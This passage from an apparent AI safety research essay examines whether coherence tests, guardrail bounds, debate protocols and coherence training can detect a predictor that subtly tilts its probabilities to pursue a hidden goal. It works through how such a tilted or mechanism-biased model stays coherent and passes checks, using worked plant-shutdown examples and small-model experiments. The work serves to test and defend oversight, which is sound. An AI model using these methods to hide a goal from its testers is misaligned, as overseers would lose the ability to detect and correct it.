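The two extra estimates can be much harder than the original question. One line in the records might settle whether a supplier changed its bearing steel, but working out what the change means for a shutdown could take a long engineering calculation. The network may also have to answer in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the Scientist AI, notes that a network approximating a Bayesian posterior is always short of computation, so it can't use the computation behind a tilt to improve accuracy.

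But an accurate predictor needs many of these estimates anyway. Bengio and colleagues require a minimum share of the training questions to be about the specified harm, because the Guardrail depends on the answers. A network that has learned to forecast the harm in many contexts could reuse those forecasts. It could also make the three estimates in parallel and combine them in one step. Multiplying the honest odds for C, 0.25, by 0.70 / 0.95, the ratio of the average weights with and without a defect, gives odds of 0.184, which is again a probability of 0.156.

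Most remote questions barely need changing. The shift in an answer equals the shift in P(H) times the difference H makes to the proposition's probability. If P(H) shifts by 0.089 and the steel is only 0.02 more likely to have changed at plants that will shut down than at plants that won't, the tilted answer differs from the honest one by 0.089 × 0.02 = 0.0018. Even if a predictor ignored the link, the gap would be smaller than GPT-OSS-120B's average profit on the stock questions.

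Ignored corrections can add up, though. Suppose a plant has 50 sensors, and each independently reads high at 99% of plants that will shut down and 94% of the others. The honest probability that all 50 are high is 0.157, and the tilted one is 0.108. A tester can also get this probability by multiplying the answers to 50 questions, each about one sensor given that the earlier ones were high. The tilt changes none of these answers by more than 0.009. If the predictor left them honest and tilted only its direct answer, the product would be 0.157 and the direct answer 0.108.

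The tester would notice the difference only if the network's ordinary errors were small. With independent errors of about 1% in each answer, the product would typically be off by 7%, and the difference would stand out. With errors of 5%, the product would typically be off by 35%, which would hide the difference. Long chains are therefore a good way to look for neglected corrections, but only in a very precise predictor.

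A fixed weight is also a crude way to pursue a goal, because it lowers the forecast of a shutdown for every reader, which suits the predictor only if a low forecast always serves the goal. If some owners inspect when the forecast is high and others when it is low, a predictor trying to prevent inspections would have to work out how each reader will react and weight its forecasts accordingly. This takes more computation, and because the answers no longer come from one table, a tester can expose the difference by changing the stated stakes.

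### How rare coordinated errors are

A distortion could take little compute to run and still be unlikely to arise. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) makes this argument with the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a player has to make about 100 moves, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio uses the negative logarithm of this probability, about 664 bits, to measure how much agency winning requires. He argues that predictors with enough agency to be dangerous make up an exponentially small share of all predictors.

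Bengio and colleagues consider a mental-health chatbot whose replies have to pass the Guardrail. The chatbot could severely harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each only if the Guardrail wrongly approved 10,000 replies. Suppose 1% of Predictors with the same training loss make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The authors add that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

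The theorem is the bound C × R, and its proof is short. Sort the Predictors into bands of similar training loss. Before training, the dangerous share of any band is at most R. Training multiplies that share by at most C, so afterwards it is at most C × R in every band, and therefore also overall. With R at one in a billion and C at 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Everything that could be wrong is in the premises:

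- The harm takes many coordinated errors. A harm that one bad answer could cause is outside the argument.
- Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss.
- Training doesn't concentrate on them. No part of the training rewards consequences, but dangerous Predictors might by accident share some feature, such as the shape of their gradients, that training does favour.
- The honest posterior would itself be safe behind the Guardrail, and nobody has built a bias into the prior or the data. The bound doesn't use this premise, but the wider safety argument does.

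Bengio and colleagues support the second premise with a geometric argument. They represent a Predictor's errors on all possible questions as a vector with one dimension per question. The loss fixes the vector's length, and in the simplest case its direction is random. A Predictor counts as dangerous if at least a tenth of the vector's squared length lies along the dimensions that matter for the harm. With 1,000 dimensions, of which 10 matter, their formula puts the share of dangerous Predictors below 10⁻³¹. A real Predictor would have vastly more dimensions, making the share even smaller.

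### One rule, many errors

The argument's weak point is that a single rule can produce all the errors. A network with a bias against reporting harm would lower all 10,000 of its answers about the chatbot. The share of networks that do this is at least the share that contain the rule, which doesn't shrink as the number of affected answers grows.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses this measure when it discusses hidden goals. A theory that needs ten extra bits to describe a hidden agenda has a prior probability 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times lower, however many predictions the agenda changes. By the same calculation, a 100-bit rule would have a share of about 10⁻³⁰, and a share of 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ would correspond to a rule of about 66,000 bits. The paper discusses the prior over theories, and it is a guess that randomly initialised networks behave similarly.

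A share of 10⁻³⁰ would still be reassuring, but nobody knows how long the rule has to be. In an accurate network that already forecasts the harm, a tilt might need only a connection from that forecast to the other answers. If 20 bits were enough, the share would be about one in a million, and a training process that multiplied that share by 1,000 would produce a dangerous Predictor about once in 1,000 runs.

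The same problem appears in the geometry. If the errors of real networks vary mainly along 20 directions instead of 1,000, and one of these shifts all the harm estimates together, about 16% of random arrows would have at least a tenth of their squared length along that direction. Half of those, or 8%, would understate the harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can collapse if the harmful errors line up with directions that many networks share. Since R is the largest share in any band, one such band is enough to make the bound useless.

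Go shows why the number of bits can mislead. A program that searched every possible line of play would contain little more than the rules of the game, and it would not need to be any longer to win 1,000 games instead of one. Such a program is impossible because it would take too long to run. A tilt takes only about three times as much computation as an honest answer, so it faces no comparable obstacle.

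Bengio and colleagues reply that such errors would raise the training loss, and they also suggest a test that applies directly to tilts. Researchers could compare networks with the same loss and see whether gradients, curvature or other quantities available to the training process predict which networks are dangerous. If they do, training could favor the dangerous ones. There seem to be no published measurements of how often a rule like a tilt arises by chance.

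### Questioning provers who cannot confer

In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited power to check whether the prover's claim is true. In 1988 Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced a version with several provers, who can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin. A predictor without memory is in a similar position when a tester questions it in separate sessions.

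Suppose two provers claim that the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. The verifier picks a random link and asks the first prover for the colours at both ends. It asks the second prover for the colour at one of those ends, chosen at random. If no such colouring exists, the second prover's answers must give the same colour to both ends of at least one link. When the verifier picks that link, the first prover must either admit that the colours match or contradict the second prover about one of the ends. With 100 links, the verifier has at least a 1/200 chance of catching the lie in each round, so about 600 rounds give a 95% chance of catching it.

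The provers have unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't depend on lying being computationally hard. They fail because no legal colouring exists, and the verifier can detect this because it knows the network and checks that linked points have different colours. The consistency check only forces the provers to stick to one colouring. Coherence tests likewise force a predictor to stick to one joint distribution, which a tilted model already does. To show that this distribution is wrong, the tester needs something to compare it with, such as the result of opening the component.

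AI safety researchers use a related technique in *debate*, where two AI systems argue about a question and a person judges. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on OpenAI's 2019 debate research, describes *cross-examination*, in which a debater puts a question to a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later part of the argument. This catches a debater who uses an ambiguous word and decides what it means only when challenged, but not one whose answers all follow from a rule fixed in advance.

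### Flaws that nobody can find

A liar can also have the easier task. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, in which a debater splits a false claim into parts so that both sides know one part is wrong but neither can find it. For example, a fast test can show that the product of two huge primes isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into intervals and says that none contains a factor. To point to the false interval, the opponent would have to factor the number.

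If a predictor assigned probability 1 to "this number is prime" and gave every interval zero probability of containing a factor, its answers would be coherent. The tester could catch it only by running the fast primality test, which makes the main claim checkable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol that makes the opponent's task easier. A *prover* splits a claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* gives probabilities for them without having to find the flaw. The prover says whether a probability is too high or too low and picks a subclaim to split further. In each round, the prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities differ from its previous probability in the direction the prover named. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities. For this judgement, the protocol queries the prover with no other debate context, much like a fresh session in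 a coherence test.

In prover-estimator debate, an estimator can provably always find probabilities that the prover can't, on average, tell from the truth, even if neither can solve the subproblems. The number of times the estimator must consult a copy of the prover grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q) / δ², where q is the number of subclaims per round and δ is the largest advantage the prover may have. Going from two subclaims to five multiplies that number by 1,280. The exponential factor comes from writing out a probability for every combination of answers. A tilted model avoids this by calculating each answer only when someone asks for it.

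An honest prover needs a *stable* argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. "Most studies support this drug" is stable if two thirds of the studies do, since overturning it takes errors in a sixth of all studies. An honest prover loses when a true claim rests on a delicate chain of steps, because the estimator can give many of the steps low probabilities. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original theorem, which defined stability with conditional instead of marginal probabilities.

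In the plant example, the protocol can catch a coherent distortion that a coherence test would miss, but only if the debate reaches a question a person can judge. Suppose the estimator gives H a probability of 0.10, as in the spot distortion, and the prover splits H into "C and H" and "not-C and H". The estimator gives these 0.12 and 0.08, which add up to 0.20, so the prover gains 0.10 on average before the protocol scales the rewards. A tilted estimator gives H 0.111 and the parts 0.067 and 0.044, which add up to 0.111, so the prover gains nothing in that round. If the debate reaches the question of whether the component is defective and a person can judge it, the prover gains 0.044 on average, because the component is defective at 20% of such plants and the estimator's figure is 15.6%. Against a mechanism-biased estimator, the prover would gain nothing from that question either. The debate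 would have to reach a question that someone can settle about how often defective components cause shutdowns.

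## What training for coherence does to the evidence

Developers can train a predictor on the same relations that testers check. They have a good reason to, since for any incoherent set of answers, some coherent set scores better however the questions resolve. But passing a coherence test is less informative if developers have trained the network to pass it. How much less depends on whether the training corrects a distorted answer or adjusts the linked answers until they agree with it.

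### Turning coherence into a training signal

Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a penalty. Developers generate sets of linked questions, collect the network's answers, compute the largest guaranteed profit with the linear program, and adjust the weights to reduce it. They don't need the true answers, so they can generate as many training questions as they like. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that the linear program would also make a good reward for reinforcement learning, because it scores a whole set of answers exactly and may be less noisy than a learned reward.

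Raising a price slightly lowers the bettor's profit by that amount times the stake, so training raises the answers the bettor buys and lowers those the bettor sells. For the spot distortion, the bettor buys H and sells its two parts. If all three answers adjust equally easily, training raises H and lowers both honest answers at the same speed until they reach the nearest coherent set, which is 0.133 for H, 0.087 for "C and H" and 0.047 for "not-C and H". The penalty is then zero, but H is still too low to trigger an inspection. Training has also removed the contradiction that a tester could have used to detect the problem.

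Other training signals compare the network's answers with numbers from outside it. A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, builds an object in steps and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a given score. For the plant, the network could choose a value for C and then for H, with the four cells of the honest table as scores. A *balance condition* requires the flow of probability into "defective" (0.20), times the probability that the next step is a shutdown (0.60), to equal the flow into "defective and shut down" (0.12). Training penalises any mismatch.

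Schmitt and colleagues apply a similar idea to amortized Bayesian inference. By Bayes' rule, the prior times the likelihood, divided by the correct posterior, is the same for every hypothesis and equals the probability of the evidence. For a shutdown, the two hypotheses give 0.12 / 0.60 and 0.08 / 0.40, which both equal 0.20. Their self-consistency loss measures how much this quotient varies across hypotheses.

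The table shows which signals penalise the two coherent but biased models, assuming that the scores, priors and likelihoods come from the honest table.

| Training signal | Tilted model | Mechanism-biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage penalty | no penalty | no penalty |
| Self-consistency loss on C given H | no penalty | no penalty |
| Self-consistency loss on C given not-H | no penalty | penalty |
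| Balance condition over all four worlds | penalty | penalty |

The self-consistency loss misses the tilted model in both cases because tilting doesn't change any answer conditional on H or on not-H. The balance condition detects both models, but only because the scores are accurate. If someone halved the scores of the shutdown worlds, the same condition would train the network into the tilted model.

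Bengio and colleagues don't give a formula for the Scientist AI's objective, but they require the Bayesian posterior to be its only minimiser. An arbitrage penalty alone wouldn't meet this requirement, because every coherent table of probabilities minimises the penalty. Andrews says of his own proposal that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have a terrible prior, so developers also need other training signals.

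### Consequence invariance

The Scientist AI design also requires that training not favour a Predictor because of what its answers would cause. This applies to the objective, the rule for updating the weights and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep. For example, developers can't keep whichever version had the lowest forecasting error after deployment, because that could favour versions whose published forecasts made events easier to predict. They can still penalise a wrong forecast of a shutdown and add observed consequences to the dataset for a later training run.

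The formal version uses *shuffles*, which rearrange the possible worlds without changing the past or the prior probability of any event. Suppose a plant has a defective component and shuts down if a random draw from ten equally likely numbers gives 1 to 6. A shuffle can relabel the numbers so that "1 to 6" becomes "5 to 10". Both events have a probability of 0.60, and a *consequence-invariant* predictor gives them the same probability. The tilted model, which halves the weight of every shutdown world, gives 3/7 = 0.43 to the first and 5/7 = 0.71 to the second.

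The Bayesian posterior passes the test because it gives an event and its shuffled counterpart the same probability. The shuffle changes neither the prior nor the past, which includes the dataset, so the two probabilities remain equal after conditioning on the data. A predictor that answers 0.50 to every question also passes.

Bengio and colleagues require the training process to treat a Predictor and its shuffled version alike. They don't expect this symmetry of the network itself during training, since its random errors will almost certainly favour some events over their counterparts. A bonus for avoiding shutdowns would break the requirement, because the shuffled Predictor would earn a different bonus. The arbitrage penalty seems compatible with it, since a shuffle preserves the logical relations between events.

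The shuffle condition is hard to turn into a test because a tester would have to find a counterpart to the harmful event and describe it in a question, and real plants have no numbered draw to ask about. The condition also doesn't constrain events already determined by the past.

### Training experiments on small models

Dragonevskiy trained language models, mainly the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with an arbitrage penalty. According to his own records, he again set the pass marks in advance. In the first experiment, four control runs trained the model only to answer factual questions. Four other runs added a penalty equal to the largest profit a bettor could make by combining two of the model's answers, which concerned either a statement and its negation or the same statement in two question formats.

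The median profit on negations was 0.237 before training, 0.331 after training on facts alone, and 0.003 with the penalty. But two of the four penalised runs fell to chance on questions that required chaining comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, every answer was 0.5, and in the other, the answers were extreme and consistent with each other but no longer tracked the truth.

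He then added a calibration term, the squared difference between the model's answer and the truth for statements whose truth he knew. He ran the penalised and control versions ten times each. In a later experiment he removed the penalty and kept the calibration term, to see which of the two caused the improvement.

| Training | Median profit on negations | Mean profit across formats |
|---|---|---|
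| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and calibration | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, calibration and arbitrage penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The calibration term more than halved the control's negation profit, and the penalty removed nearly all the rest. Only the penalty reduced disagreement between formats. The remaining profit of 0.041 means the two answers still differed by about 0.08 on average. The penalised models answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for the controls. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard, the minimum needed to pass.

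Coherence also improved on a pattern the penalty never covered. If one mountain is higher than a second and the second is higher than a third, the first must be higher than the third. Training with the penalty lowered the profit on such triples from 0.0036 to 0.0015, while training on facts alone raised it to 0.020. The improvement over the untrained model is small in absolute terms, and the test sentences came from the same template families as the training sentences.

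Phi-3.5-mini, from a different developer, showed similar gains, with its mean profit across formats falling from 0.125 to 0.061. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was less stable. One of its four runs collapsed on factual questions, although none of four later runs with different settings did.

Dragonevskiy also found that a model can be extremely confident even when profit is low. He scored confidence from 0 for an answer of 0.50 to 1 for an answer of 0 or 1, so 0.90 scores 0.53 and 0.99 scores 0.92. Even before he trained it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 1 on almost every kind of question, including questions about invented people and objects, where an honest answer is often near 0.50. SmolLM3, another small model, was much less confident about invented subjects than about real ones, as a model should be. Testers should therefore report confidence alongside profit and include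 questions about invented things.

### How much a pass is worth

As an invented example, suppose that before training for coherence, 80% of predictors without a goal-driven distortion pass a test, compared with 20% of those with such a distortion. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a predictor has no such distortion by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so a tester who started at a 50% probability would raise it to 80%.

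Suppose that after training for coherence, 98% of networks without a goal pass and 95% of networks with one pass. A pass then multiplies the odds that a network has no goal by 0.98 / 0.95 = 1.03, which moves the tester from 50% to 50.8% confidence that it has none. It would take 45 independent passes to match one pass on an untrained network, and passes on the same network aren't independent, because a single tilt would explain all of them. A failure is still more informative than a pass, since it multiplies the odds of a goal by 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5, compared with 4 before training, but failures are now rare.

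Developers can have this effect without aiming for coherence. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for forecasting outcomes well and found fewer arbitrage violations afterwards.

The calculation so far assumes that training doesn't change the share of distorted predictors. Suppose that half of 100 predictors start with a spot distortion, and training corrects 30 of them and makes the other 20 coherent but biased. A trained predictor then has an 80% chance of being free of the distortion before testing, and a pass raises this only to 80.5%. Training has improved the predictors, but passing the test is now almost no evidence that a predictor is free of the distortion. The tester's confidence depends instead on knowing that training corrected 30 of the 50 distorted predictors. Coherence tests can't reveal this, because the corrected and the biased predictors all have an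 arbitrage profit near zero.

Researchers could estimate that figure by giving networks a known distortion, training them for coherence, and checking whether H returns to its honest value. No such results seem to have been published. Dragonevskiy's tests on ordinary errors suggest either outcome is possible. When he replaced an untrained model's answers with the nearest coherent ones, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a statement and its negation but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. The fall came from cases where making the answers agree moved a shaky answer further from the truth.

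### Coherence combined with checkable questions

Training for coherence may still help expose errors. Without pressure towards coherence, a predictor can answer every checkable question correctly and distort only the answers nobody can check. The spot distortion is an example. Its answer for C is the honest 0.20, so opening components would never expose it. Enforced coherence makes the error in H spread to linked answers, some of which may be checkable.

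Suppose a predictor gives C a probability of 0.20 when its answer will only be filed and 0.10 when an inspection depends on it. A penalty on the difference between the two contexts would pull both answers towards 0.15, and a tester who compared the contexts would find no difference. But the filed answer, which had been correct, would now be wrong too. Inspecting about 256 components would show this at two standard errors. If the developers also trained on the results of inspections, both answers would move towards 0.20.

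The tester can combine coherence with ground truth by putting the measured defect rate into the linear program as if it were one of the predictor's answers. For the tilted model, "C and H" (0.067) and "C and not-H" (0.089) add to 0.156, while the measured rate is 0.20. The arbitrage profit rises from zero to 0.015, so the combined test detects this model's error once there are enough inspections to measure the rate precisely.

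The mechanism-biased model gives 0.060 and 0.140, which add to 0.20, and its profit stays at zero. Training on inspection results can even push a network towards this kind of bias. In the earlier example, the arbitrage penalty left "C and H" at 0.087. If training also holds C at 0.20, "C and not-H" has to rise to 0.113, and the probability of a shutdown given a defect becomes 0.43 instead of 0.60. The answers are then coherent and the checkable one is right, but H is still too low.

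Questions about early signs of a shutdown can close much of this gap. The alarm that sounds at 90% of plants that will shut down and 10% of plants that won't sounds at 26% of all plants. Coherence requires

0.26 = P(H) × 0.90 + (1 − P(H)) × 0.10,

and the only solution is P(H) = 0.20. A predictor that puts H at 0.10 has to get at least one of the three alarm rates wrong. For example, it could say that the alarm sounds at 19% of plants that keep running, and the tester could compare this with past records.

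Even if too few plants have shut down for anyone to check the 90% rate, it can't exceed 100%, so P(H) must be at least 0.16 / 0.90 = 0.178, which is above the owner's inspection threshold. This bound restricts the predictor's answer for H only if the predictor is coherent and its answers about alarms are correct.

The bound assumes that the 10% figure from past plants also holds for current ones. A biased predictor could claim that newer alarms are more sensitive, and the tester would have to check that claim separately. The method also needs far more data for rare harms. If the same alarm preceded explosions, halving the probability of an explosion from 0.002 to 0.001 would change the overall alarm rate by only 0.0008, and detecting that change at two standard errors would take data from more than half a million plants.

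### What to hold back, and when to test

Withholding some templates from training helps detect a network that is coherent only on the trained ones. Dragonevskiy's results on comparisons of three things show that coherence can spread to untrained templates, but in his first experiment the profit on untrained conjunctions barely changed, from 0.070 to 0.069. If coherence does spread to a withheld template, passing the test on that template shows that the network has learned to be coherent in general, but a network with a coherent bias has learned this too.

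The most valuable tests to withhold from training are those that a coherent but biased model can fail. They include comparisons of the model's answers under opposite stated stakes, comparisons of its answers about observing and intervening, and some of the questions whose answers can be checked. For example, developers could train on inspection results from most suppliers and reserve the rest for the testers. A network that had only learned the defect rates of the suppliers in its training data might still give biased answers about the others.

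Andrews advises developers to fix a role for each batch of questions, such as "weather forecaster", and to require coherence only within that role, because it isn't clear that answers in different roles should agree. This would leave comparisons between roles out of training, so they could still serve as tests. Dragonevskiy's penalty, by contrast, compares answers across formats. Developers could apply a similar penalty when answers differ across wordings or languages, since a preference for some outcome wouldn't obviously explain those differences. They could reserve comparisons between different stated stakes for testing, but then training wouldn't directly correct a predictor that responded to the stakes.

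Testers should also examine a copy of the network from before the coherence penalty starts. If that copy lowered its answers whenever an inspection depended on them, later agreement between the contexts would offer little reassurance. Comparing later copies can show how the contradiction disappeared. Training has corrected the distortion if H rises from 0.10 to 0.20 while its parts stay at 0.12 and 0.08, but has only hidden it if the parts fall until their sum matches H.

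The Scientist AI may have no earlier copy from before coherence training, because its objective would push the Predictor towards a coherent posterior from the first step. Its earliest versions would be incoherent for ordinary reasons, so a distortion would be hard to see. Developers could train a second network without the terms that directly penalise contradictions, as in Dragonevskiy's control runs, but its behaviour would be only indirect evidence about the first.

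The strength of the evidence from a pass also depends on what developers do after a failed test. If they discard the network and start again from new random weights, the first pass still multiplies the odds of "no goal" by 4 at the original pass rates, however many networks they discarded. If they keep training the failed network on the questions it failed, the pass rates of distorted and undistorted predictors move closer together, and the multiplier falls towards 1. Restarting is expensive for a large network, so developers will be tempted to keep training it instead. If they do, they need new tests of a kind that the extra training didn't target.
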